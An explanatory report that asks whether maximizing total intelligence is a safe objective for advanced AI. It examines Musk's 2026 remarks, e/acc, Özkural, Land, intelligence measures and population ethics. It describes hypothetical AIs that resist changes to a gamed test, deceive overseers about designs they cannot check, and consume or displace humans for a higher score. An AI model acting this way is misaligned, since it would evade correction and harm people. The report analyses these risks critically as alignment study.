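# Is Maximizing Total Intelligence a Safe Objective for Advanced AI?

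## The proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

Some technologists hold that advanced AI should value intelligence itself. On this view, a good future contains as much intelligence as possible, and it matters little whether brains or computers do the thinking. A *value specification* states what an AI system is to treat as good and try to bring about. The *total-intelligence objective* is a value specification that ranks futures by the sum of intelligence they contain, over all minds and all times. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI developer xAI, proposed a version of it in February 2026. Members of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological growth, had published something similar in 2022.

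The proposal is as much an ethical one as an engineering one. Adding up intelligence across all the minds that might ever exist raises questions that philosophers have asked about total happiness, such as whether new lives can make up for lost ones.

### Musk's February 2026 interview

Musk's fullest statement came in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked about SpaceX's planned settlement on Mars, which Musk wants so that civilization and consciousness would survive a disaster on Earth. Patel pointed out that Grok, xAI's model, would be on the ship too, and asked why AI, if it is the main danger, would not follow the settlers. Musk replied that he was not sure AI was his main worry. He said the important thing is that consciousness, or intelligence, continues, and that most future intelligence will be artificial anyway.

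Musk estimated that AI will exceed the sum of all human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and that if the trend holds, the human share will at some point drop below 1%. He also spoke of "petawatts of intelligence", although petawatts are a unit of power. When Patel asked who would be in charge of such a civilization, Musk said he found it hard to imagine that humans would be. Later in the conversation he said that if there were a million times as much silicon intelligence as biological, it would be foolish to assume that anyone could keep control of it. He said people can make sure that AI has "values that cause intelligence to be propagated into the ...".

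Musk then brought in xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. He reasoned that an AI with that mission has to be curious and to exist, so it will want more intelligence, of more kinds, lasting longer. Humanity's expansion follows "as a corollary", he argued, because a curious AI would find humans interesting and want to see what becomes of them. Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three separate aims. Musk answered that the first includes the other two.

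Musk's own remarks leave it unclear how reliable the corollary is. He said it is good if intelligence continues into the future, and that this would "ideally" include human intelligence. He called himself very pro-human and wanted people to be "along for the ride". He also said he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, which would be largely unnecessary if the mission already guaranteed it. He presented all of this as a matter of probabilities, and as better than not trying.

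In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Musk's ideas on the subject "confused at best". That is harsh for remarks made in conversation, but Musk does move between at least four objectives as if they were one.

### Four objectives in one

- Total intelligence. AI should spread intelligence and make it last, and the more of it there is, the better. This is the plain reading of the remark about values that propagate intelligence, and it is what "total-intelligence objective" refers to.
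- Intelligence plus consciousness. Musk also said that one should "maximize the probable light cone of consciousness and intelligence". A light cone is the region of space and time that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach, so the phrase means roughly "as much as possible, as far as possible, allowing for the odds". Consciousness means that there is something it is like to be the mind in question. Musk conceded that its presence in machines is more debatable than the presence of intelligence.
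- Scope and scale. When Patel asked why an AI would not find robots more interesting than people, Musk said that amount is only half of the matter. Many copies of one robot add little. Variety counts too, and he applied this to types of intelligence and to types of consciousness.
- Understanding the universe. The AI is to find out what is true about the world, and everything else follows from that.

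These aims can lead to different decisions. Suppose a civilization has met all its needs and has the energy of one more star to use. To maximize total intelligence, it should probably copy its most capable machine as many times as the energy allows, whether or not that machine is conscious. If consciousness also counts, it should accept fewer or less capable machines in order to have conscious ones. If variety counts, it should build many kinds of mind, including some that are much less intelligent than others, and these might include humans. If the aim is to understand the universe, it might build few new minds and use most of the energy for a particle accelerator.

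The fourth objective also differs from the rest in structure. Something has *final value* if it is good for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is good for what it leads to. In the first three objectives, intelligence has final value, either alone or together with consciousness. In the fourth, understanding has final value and minds are a means to it. Musk gets from the fourth to the others by arguing that understanding requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness. That is plausible, but it shows only that some intelligence is necessary. An astronomer needs a telescope, but the best observatory isn't necessarily the one with the most telescopes. An AI that cared about understanding would stop adding minds once more of them taught it nothing new, while one that cared about total intelligence would have no reason to stop.

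Musk seems to have held the instrumental version first. Fortune (2024) quoted him saying that the more people expand "the scope and scale of consciousness", the better they can understand the nature of the universe. In the same article, Jeff Bezos, who owns the rival rocket company Blue Origin, also wanted to increase a total, but his was the number of people. He wished for a trillion humans in the solar system, enough for a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins at any one time.

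### What Musk has said since

Musk has not changed his position on control. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, reports that he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans would no longer be in charge of the world within ten. In August he told staff at Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX had bought, that AI beyond human control is inevitable and that SpaceX should therefore build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thought this made no sense, because it is unclear why it would matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. One answer, which Musk does not give in Landymore's account, is that whoever builds it first may get to choose its values. But those values would have to be right from the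 start, because on Musk's premise nobody could correct them afterwards.

Musk has said different things about the goal itself. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted his hope that humans are "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital successor. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) By October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he was saying that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as humanity's success, while still warning about AI's risks. This view is close to the total-intelligence objective and gives less prominence to his earlier hope that humans are more than a boot loader.

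Later the same month, Musk argued for the fourth objective in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 excerpted as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"). He named the pursuit of truth and curiosity about the universe as the principles to build into AI, again arguing that human control will not last.

Musk then gave an interview on December 1 for *God Coded*, a podcast from Tablet Studios. The same site, 虎嗅网, published excerpts under a headline with the same opening words, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In them, Musk says that everything he does serves to maximize the future light cone of *human* consciousness. He still expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But he does not think humans should give way to it, partly because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, and humans could serve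 as its backstop. He also recounts his falling-out with Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk had insisted that the future must include humans and not only machine consciousness, and Page called him a speciesist, someone who favors a species merely because it is his own. Musk also speaks well of a different objective he heard at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, that AI should maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, so long as people do not harm one another.

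The host, Liel Leibovitz, asked Musk on what grounds someone who does not believe that God made humans in his image could call human consciousness superior to a really advanced AI. In *Were humans created in God's image?*, Giatti reports Musk's reply that there is a good chance God did make humans in his image. That answer does not appeal to the value of intelligence. Someone who ranks futures by total intelligence has to base the case for humans on something other than intelligence.

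Musk has voiced support for the total-intelligence objective but sometimes contradicts it, so it should not be read as the settled policy of his AI company. That company is now part of SpaceX, and Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported in October that it is changing its name from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. The objective still deserves to be judged on its merits, and Musk was not the first to consider it.

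### Two earlier versions

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger beff, sets out the principles of the effective accelerationists, or e/acc. Its argument starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea in thermodynamics that, under the right conditions, matter rearranges itself to capture and disperse energy. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps life find more energy to capture. The essay concludes that the universe favors futures with larger and smarter civilizations. E/acc proposes to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it along, chiefly by leaving markets and technology free to develop. The essay also credits the philosopher Nick Land with the related idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and according to beff, anyone who wants more intelligence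 in the universe would hold it back by staying anchored to the human form.

One reader objected in a comment on the essay with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger living things. The objection seems right. Even if physics favors futures full of intelligence, that only makes them likely. Whether they are good is a separate question, so an argument for valuing intelligence needs a basis other than thermodynamics.

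Unlike Musk in his interview, Beff claims that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. He dismisses the worry about highly intelligent "zombies" with no inner life, arguing that conscious minds would outcompete them. If that were so, the first two of Musk's four objectives would be nearly the same in practice. Beff's essay gives no evidence for this claim.

The AI researcher Özkural (2014) examined the objective well before either of them. *Godseed* asks what would happen if designers gave a powerful autonomous AI goals that favor no particular species. Like Page, Özkural regarded a standing preference for humans over machines as a kind of speciesism, and thought it unwise because humans will probably become machines themselves. The paper ranks eleven goals from least to most risky. Maximizing intelligence is third, after preserving and spreading life and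 culture and maximizing the number of free minds. Maximizing wisdom is fourth. The remaining seven run from energy production, through behaving like a human and seeking pleasure, to survival, control and capital.

Özkural ranks maximizing intelligence third out of eleven goals, taking intelligence to be the ability to predict well. An AI that pursued this goal would have no regard for life and would consume the matter and energy of the solar system, spreading "like a cancer" to make better predictions. The paper concludes that the goal is usable only in combination with others. Maximizing wisdom, which is very close to Musk's "understand the universe", is no safer. An AI driven by pure curiosity might torture people to find out how much pain they can stand, or digitize whole stellar systems for its archive.

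*Godseed* also anticipates the third of Musk's objectives. An AI told to maximize the number of free minds could fill the universe with identical small ones, so Özkural suggests also requiring variety or a minimum standard of conscious thought. Even the safest goal is risky, because an AI devoted to life and culture might "decimate humans to heal the earth" if they threatened the biosphere. As remedies, Özkural proposes mixing several goals, limiting the AI to a region of space or an energy budget, and forbidding it to interfere with other agents.

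The ordering of goals in these sketches isn't based on a model, and another author might well order them differently. The sketches still carry some weight because Özkural spends most of the paper's first half ridiculing the idea that a misprogrammed AI could wipe out humanity. Özkural's confidence that this won't happen rests largely on the expectations that progress will be slow and that designers can simply avoid building fully autonomous agents. The cancer comparison applies once one supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI is both autonomous and far more capable than people, and Musk's proposal starts from both assumptions.

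### Ranking futures and judging acts

*Population ethics* is the part of ethics that compares outcomes that differ in which individuals exist or how many. Unlike most everyday choices, the choice of what a superintelligent AI should build determines which minds will exist and how many.

The best-known way of making such comparisons is the *total view*, which holds that one population is better than another if its sum of wellbeing is greater. *Wellbeing* is how good a life is for the one who lives it. Write wᵢ for the wellbeing in the whole life of individual i. The total view then ranks a future by

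W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where n is the number of individuals who ever live in it. Now write qᵢ(t) for the intelligence of mind i at time t. The total-intelligence objective ranks a future by

T = Σᵢ ∫ qᵢ(t) dt

which is to say, by each mind's intelligence added up over the time it exists, and then added up over all minds. Where the outcome is uncertain, as it always is, the AI would weigh each possible total by its probability. Musk's word "probable" appears to be getting at this.

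The two formulas have the same structure, so any conclusion that depends only on that structure holds for both. But one adds up wellbeing and the other adds up intelligence. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. A newborn child is a moral patient and a pocket calculator is not, even though the calculator is better at arithmetic. Only moral patients can have wellbeing, by definition, since a life can only go well or badly for someone. It is an open question whether only moral patients can have intelligence, so an AI that maximized T might in principle be maximizing something that is good for nobody.

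Both formulas rank outcomes, but they don't specify which acts are permissible. Suppose that in one future everyone alive today lives out their life and T comes to 100. In another, somebody kills them all, puts their resources to work in new machines, and T comes to 101. The total-intelligence objective ranks the second future higher. A person could accept that ranking and still hold that nobody may bring the second future about, because killing people is wrong even when the result scores better. A rule that forbids certain acts even when they would produce a better outcome is called a *side constraint*. People who believe in maximizing something usually hold many side constraints, often without noticing. An AI whose whole value specification is "maximize T" has none, so the ranking alone determines what it does, even when the outcomes differ by only one point in a hundred.

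### What "safe" means

In this report, the objective is *safe* if a capable system that pursued it exactly would not kill, displace or disempower people who already exist, and if small errors in specifying the objective would not cause the system to do so.

Displacing people means pushing them off the land and resources they live on, and disempowering them means taking away their effective say over their own lives and the places they live in. Musk expects humans to lose control of AI whatever its values are, but they could lose that control without losing everything else. He names Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which people live freely among far superior machines, as the closest thing to a good outcome. The test for disempowerment is therefore whether pursuing the objective would give an AI reason to take away the say people would otherwise have kept.

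The second test exists because nobody will write the specification perfectly. Every term in T needs a definition that a machine can apply, including what counts as a mind, how to score its intelligence, and whether a copy counts again. A slightly wrong definition does little damage in most human affairs, but when a system maximizes a total, a small mistake about what counts may decide where all the resources go. Özkural's universe of identical small minds, for example, comes from leaving one word, "variety", out of an otherwise friendly goal.

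Both tests generously assume that the AI has the objective its designers wrote down. Developers train a modern AI model on examples and rewards rather than entering its goals directly, and the model may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Patel raised this problem with Musk, arguing that a system that designs rocket engines too complex for people to check might be rewarded for lying about them. Musk answered that physics is the one test nobody can cheat, and that xAI was working on tools to trace a model's mistakes to their source. Patel pointed out that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. We can set aside whether training could instil the total-intelligence objective at all, because if the objective is unsafe even when an AI follows it exactly, better training will not make it safe.

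## What would be added up: intelligence, consciousness or wellbeing

The total-intelligence objective adds up qᵢ(t), the intelligence of each mind at each moment, so an AI pursuing it would need a way to measure q. Researchers have proposed several measures for comparing AI systems with each other and with people. They did not design these measures to be summed over all minds and times, but anyone who tried to write the objective down would probably start from one of them. The choice of measure makes a large difference to what the AI would build.

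### A score for a single mind

The most general measure comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After reviewing psychologists' definitions, they concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game of guessing how two coins will land. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing.

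Their formula adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), for every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Legg and Hutter treat it as a rule that turns everything the agent has seen and done so far into its next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it is never more than 1.
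- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high V at chess, but describing chess takes a fairly long program, so this adds little to its score. Deep Blue also does badly in nearly all other environments. Legg and Hutter conclude that it scores below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one. Humans should do well in simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

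Υ can only be approximated, because no computer can calculate K exactly. The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it, and Legg and Hutter admit that a different machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the reason given for the weights, which is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

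The most important feature of Υ for a sum over many minds is its ceiling. V is at most 1 and the weights of all environments sum to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward and that no real computer could run. If a mind scores 0.8, upgrading it can add at most 0.2, while creating a second mind of the same kind adds 0.8. Beyond a certain point, then, the total can only grow much if there are more minds or they run for longer.

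A maximizer with limited energy would also consider the score per watt. Suppose an excellent mind scores 0.9 and needs 1,000 watts, while a crude learner scores 0.1 and needs 1 watt. A thousand watts could then run one excellent mind, for a total of 0.9, or 1,000 crude learners, for a total of 100. These figures are invented, but the weights in the formula also tend to favor crude learners. The simplest environments contribute by far the most to Υ, so a simple learner can earn a fair share of the points with little energy, and each improvement after that adds points only in environments with little weight.

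The formula even gives objects that do nothing a score slightly above zero. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and a rock does as well there as anyone. Enough rocks would therefore have a higher total score than any civilization. A designer could fix this by subtracting the rock's score from everyone's, but then the AI would mass-produce whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still does better than a rock.

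The designer also has to say where one mind ends and the next begins. Because of the ceiling, a data center that works as one mind counts for at most 1, but the same machines count for far more if the AI disconnects them. Musk presumably does not intend this. Under a measure without a ceiling, a single gigantic mind might count for more than all others together. The designer's choice of scale would therefore determine whether the best future contains one mind or trillions.

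### Learning speed and petawatts

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, took a different approach. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a system can owe its skill to built-in knowledge or to endless practice. His measure favors systems that learn a lot from a little. Leaving out some details, each task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

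Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those it practiced on. The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks.

Chollet acknowledges that the choice of tasks and their values is subjective, and he does not present this definition as the only correct one. Someone who wants to measure humanlike intelligence will give weight to tasks that matter to humans. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

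Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a mind learns and leaves out what it knows. He points out that a system scores poorly on a task it can already do when training begins. A mind that had learned everything would therefore add almost nothing to the total, and an AI maximizing the sum of these scores would do best to wipe that mind's memory and let it start again. The formula does suit its actual purpose, which is to stop developers from passing off memorization as intelligence.

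Chollet's idea led to a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI, the newest of which consists of puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But at the same reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the model was the same in both setups, it is unclear whether q should belong to the model or to the model together with its memory, and the same could be asked about a person with a notebook.

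Musk's phrase "petawatts of intelligence" suggests a cruder measure, electrical power. A petawatt is a million billion watts, or about 2,000 times the average electricity use of the United States, according to the figure Musk gave in the same conversation. People in the industry often describe data centers by their power supply, and with a given generation of chips, more power does mean more computing. But power does not work as a definition of intelligence, because it includes electricity that isn't used for computing. An AI could maximize watts by building electric heaters instead of chips. Musk told Patel that 110,000 of the latest AI chips need roughly 300 megawatts of generating capacity, and that cooling in a place as hot as Memphis can add 40% to the power needed. Measured in watts, a data center would become more intelligent whenever hot weather increased its need for cooling. A new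 chip that did the same work with half the power would count as half as intelligent, and the human brain would score low because it is efficient enough to run on about 20 watts.

Social scientists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Once people aim at an indicator, it stops being a good guide to what they care about. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish, and get more papers of lower quality. Legg and Hutter foresaw small versions of the problem for their own measure. A practical test can only cover a sample of environments, and an agent might learn how the tester picks them. An agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. Today a tester who notices such a trick can change the test, but a superintelligent AI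 whose whole objective is a high score on the old test would have reason to prevent that.

### Whether copies count

T as written adds up all minds, so a second identical copy adds as much as the first. Musk seems to disagree, since he thinks many copies of one robot add little. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't settle whether identical copies should count separately, because it scores a rule for acting, and two computers running the same program follow the same rule.

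The case for counting copies is fairly strong for conscious experience. In a 2006 paper on duplicated brains, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that two brains in identical states have two streams of experience, not one. If both are in pain, there is twice as much pain, since the existence of a duplicate doesn't make either brain's pain matter less.

Intelligence seems different. Two identical computers that prove the same theorem at the same moment have proved one theorem. The second becomes useful when it works on something else, and then it is no longer an exact copy. Someone who values intelligence for what it achieves therefore has a reason to discount copies that doesn't apply to happiness.

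The discount is hard to define, though. If exact duplicates count only once, an AI can get around this by giving each copy one different memory. If near-duplicates also count for less, the AI needs a measure of how different two minds are, and it will look for the easiest way to score well on that measure. It might succeed by making a trillion copies of the same machine, each of which has memorized a different string of random digits.

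### Intelligence that benefits nobody

None of these measures includes what life is like for the mind being measured. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness and emotion are relevant to their measure only if they affect performance. That makes sense for engineers who want to build capable machines, but less sense as a basis for deciding what the future should contain.

Imagine a system that proves deep theorems and designs new medicines but has no experiences at all. Its q is very high, but it has no wellbeing, because nothing can go well or badly for it. (Some philosophers think that a being with goals could have interests even without consciousness. Its wellbeing would then depend on whether it gets what it wants, which is still a different thing from its intelligence.)

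Suppose the system is conscious and in constant pain. If the pain does not slow it down, its q stays the same, and an AI that maximized T would have no reason to relieve the pain. If the pain made the system work slightly better, the AI would have a reason to make it worse. A hen taking a dust bath, by contrast, has very little intelligence but is enjoying herself, as far as anyone can tell. The AI would get a higher T by burning her feed for electricity than by letting her eat it.

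The mind in pain is also a problem for Musk's second objective, intelligence plus consciousness. Under that objective, the unfeeling system counts for less, but the suffering one still counts in full. To avoid this, the sum has to depend on whether experiences are good or bad for whoever has them, which would make it at least partly a sum of wellbeing.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society, more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no conscious beings to benefit from it. He compared it to a Disneyland without children. T could rank such a society very highly. Bostrom also thought that competition might produce such a society. Digital minds might find it more productive to split their work among specialized modules, and the most productive arrangement of modules might not be conscious.

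The effective accelerationist beff expects the reverse, that conscious minds would outcompete the "zombies". Philosophers usually define zombies as behaving exactly like conscious beings, and zombies of that kind couldn't be outcompeted, because competition depends only on behavior. The claim makes sense if consciousness does some job that unconscious systems do less well, and there is some reason to think it does. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that various theories of what consciousness does tie it to specific cognitive abilities. If one of those theories is right, the abilities that make humans good at learning new things may depend on consciousness. But a machine might get the same abilities in another way, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

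Current AI also poses a problem for beff's claim. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Heylighen argues that language models cannot feel or suffer, because they have no vulnerable body to keep alive. He also mentions that the biologist Richard Dawkins, a well-known skeptic, seems convinced that his chatbot is conscious. If Heylighen is right, unconscious intelligence already exists and competes very well with the conscious kind. Beff's claim could still hold if Dawkins is right, but even then the winners would be the minds that were best at competing, and they might not be happy.

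### Nick Land's argument for intelligence

Everything so far is compatible with intelligence being good only for what it leads to, but Nick Land, one of the thinkers behind accelerationism, holds that intelligence is the only real end. He rejects the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom stated in 2012 and which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. Heylighen recounts a similar story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI told to maximize happiness fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Critics have objected that a machine that confused happiness with smiles could hardly be superintelligent, but according to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent AI could know the difference and still pursue smiles.

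Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the core of Land's reply. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself, acquire resources, use them efficiently and find new methods. Land calls these "Omohundro drives", after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and the other side accepts that they exist.
2. Nature has never produced a final value except by letting an instrumental one grow out of proportion.
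3. It is hopeless to look for purposes outside nature.
4. Therefore the Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". For Land, the greatest of them is the drive of an intelligence to improve itself.

The first premise is the least controversial, but it supports less than Land needs. An agent that wants intelligence as a means to a goal wants only as much as the goal requires. In Pollack's example, someone who wants to drive to Akron needs a car but has no reason to keep buying cars after arriving.

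Pollack thinks the second premise may be true and calls the third a statement of faith. More importantly, the conclusion doesn't follow. If parental love began as a means of spreading genes but people came to value it for its own sake, it is now a final value, whatever its origin. So the second premise explains how people came to have ends other than the Omohundro drives, which contradicts the conclusion that they have none. Intelligence also evolved because it helped animals survive, so its origin doesn't make it a better candidate for a final value than love. Pollack adds that if purposes don't come from nature, people are free to choose their own, and that he might choose the health and happiness of human societies.

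In online debates in 2025 and 2026, Land's sympathizers also argued that an AI that improves itself without restriction will outcompete any AI that has to serve some other goal, so in the long run self-improvement will become the goal instead of a means to one. Critics replied that a world government could limit competition by holding off rival AIs, as an immune system can in principle hold off infections. The sympathizers doubted that anything escapes selection forever. But even if nothing does, the paper-clip AI need not lose. It can grow as fast as its rivals and put off making paper clips until it has won, since it can see that it will end up with more of them that way. And as with beff's thermodynamics, showing that an outcome is likely does not show that it is good.

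One of Land's defenders argued that maximizing intelligence would be good because only growing intelligence can generate new value, whereas a universe full of paper clips is dead. Asked what "value" meant, the defender answered, half joking, that it is whatever the most intelligent agent finds interesting. This definition assumes the link between intelligence and value that the argument was supposed to prove.

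A commenter on Pollack's post recommends another essay by Land, "Will-to-Think", as a better answer to why intelligence should come first. The essay reworks a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Gandhi has to decide whether he trusts anything more than intelligence. Land thinks that refusing the pill for a reason would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would be relying on thinking to reject thinking.

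One critic pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options, since he could look for a pill less likely to disturb his values, or first try to work out which changes to them would be improvements. Land also confuses using thought with wanting as much of it as possible. A mathematician may think carefully and, without contradiction, decide to put her work away and visit her sister in the hospital. Land's more practical point is that a superior mind would solve any problem better. If so, intelligence is an excellent means to whatever people want, which again makes its value instrumental.

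Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an avowed polemic against Land, charges that his position "immunizes itself against reasons". The charge seems fair at least for "Will-to-Think", which treats any reasoned objection as a concession that thinking comes first.

The orthogonality thesis has its own difficulties. An agent's goals depend on its concepts, and when it learns that a concept was confused, it has to decide what it wanted all along. For this reason, some participants in the debates thought that Land and the orthogonality thesis were both wrong. Heylighen goes further and argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values and knowledge from their training text. He adds that an intelligence without values could not tell which of countless facts are relevant to its task.

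Both points are plausible as accounts of how minds develop, but neither supports Land's view. Even if an AI needs some values to think, it need not value intelligence for its own sake. The language models Heylighen describes take their goals from users and have no drive to preserve themselves, which is nearly the opposite of what Land expects. The safe assumption for designers is that an AI will not discover the right final goal merely by becoming smarter. If they give it T, it may well understand every objection to T and still pursue T.

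### What perfectionism supports

A better argument for valuing intelligence comes from *perfectionism*, the view that a good life consists in developing certain capacities and using them well. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who defended this view in his 1993 book *Perfectionism*, holds that knowing things and achieving difficult goals through rational action are good in themselves, even if they make nobody happier. He values knowledge of general principles that explain a great deal more highly than trivia, and carrying out a long, complicated plan more highly than a series of easy successes.

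Many people would agree that understanding has value apart from happiness. If two people were equally happy, but one understood a good deal about the universe and the other had believed nonsense all her life, most parents would want the first life for their child. If they are right, a future that contained only contented hens would lack something important that would not be counted in a sum of pleasure. The same idea is part of the appeal of Musk's wish to understand the universe.

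But perfectionism doesn't support T. Hurka values knowledge and achievement, while Υ and Chollet's measure both score a capacity. A genius who spent her life counting grains of sand would still score high but have very little of what Hurka values. Hurka also counts goods beyond the intellect. His 1993 book includes bodily excellence, and *The Best Things in Life* (2011) lists pleasure, virtue and love alongside knowledge and achievement. Someone who accepts such a list can regret that the hen will never understand astronomy and still refuse to keep a brilliant mind in constant pain for the sake of its theorems. An AI that maximized T would have no reason to refuse, because pain is not part of T.

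## How a sum ranks possible populations

An AI with T as its objective and some measure of q would still have to decide how many minds to build and how large to make them, because T alone does not determine either. Which population has the highest total depends on how much intelligence a mind gains from extra resources.

### One budget, several ideal populations

Let f(r) be the intelligence of a mind that uses r units of resources, and suppose the AI has R units to share out. If it builds n equal minds, each gets r = R/n, and at any moment they add up to

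n × f(r) = R × f(r)/r

The AI can't change R, so it should build minds of whatever size gives the highest f(r)/r, the most intelligence per unit of r. Summing over time multiplies this figure by how long the minds run. One mind that runs for a century counts the same as a hundred such minds that run for a year each, one after another.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 units of resources to divide among minds, and a mind's intelligence is the square root of its share, so that doubling its intelligence takes four times the resources. A single mind with all the resources scores 1,000. A million minds with one unit each score 1 apiece, for a total of 1,000,000. If even smaller minds were possible, a hundred million of them with a hundredth of a unit each would total 10,000,000.

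If intelligence is instead the square of a mind's resources, a single mind with the whole budget scores 1 trillion, while the million one-unit minds still total 1 million. To maximize the total, the AI should then give the whole budget to one mind.

Neither case is very realistic, because a mind usually needs some equipment before it can think at all. Suppose this equipment takes 100 units per mind, and a mind with s more units for thinking has an intelligence of √s. Intelligence per unit, √s/(100 + s), is highest when s is also 100. The population with the highest total is therefore 5,000 minds that use 200 units each and have an intelligence of 10, for a total of 50,000. With smaller minds, too many units go to equipment (8,000 minds of intelligence 5 total 40,000), and larger minds gain too little from the extra thinking (2,000 minds of intelligence 20 also total 40,000).

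If a human also scores 10 but needs 10,000 units, the same resources could run 50 of the new minds, which total 500. The human is as intelligent as any of these minds and ranks lower only because of the extra resources needed. A human brain runs on very little power, but a person also needs farmland, a house and much else. To be worth keeping under T, a human of intelligence 10 would have to live on 200 units.

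These figures are invented, but the last result doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Under T, people keep their resources only if no other use of those resources would produce more intelligence.

The shape of the curve is also partly a matter of definition. If a designer raises every score to the fourth power, individual minds keep the same ranking. But √r becomes r², and the best population changes from a million tiny minds to one giant mind. To choose between the two scales, the designer would have to say what it means for one mind to be twice as intelligent as another, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

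The total view of wellbeing also needs a scale of this kind, with a zero point. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that philosophers usually put zero where a life becomes worth living. Adding a life below that point lowers the total, so the total view implies a reason not to create miserable people. By contrast, a mind can hardly have less than zero intelligence, so under T creating a mind is never bad in itself. It can only be a worse use of resources than creating a different one.

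### The Repugnant Conclusion and the utility monster

Philosophers knew both extremes, the million tiny minds and the single giant, from the study of total wellbeing. Derek Parfit described the many-minds case in 1984 and called it the *Repugnant Conclusion*. He starts with at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. If the total view is right, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living" (quoted in Ryberg (2019), *Repugnant Conclusion*). For example, if the ten billion people have a wellbeing of 100 each, more than a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each would have a higher total.

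The counterpart for intelligence is that, for any population of brilliant minds, some larger population of barely intelligent ones is better. T implies this whatever the curve looks like, because the claim only ranks populations, with no limit on resources. The curve does determine whether an AI with limited resources would build the larger population, and with square-root returns it would.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and think people resist it because of bias. They can say that each of those trillion lives is, by stipulation, at least slightly good for the person living it. A supporter of T can't say this about a trillion dim machines, which may have no wellbeing at all. The machines also wouldn't achieve what people admire intelligence for, such as working out how the universe began, because each could barely tell hot from cold.

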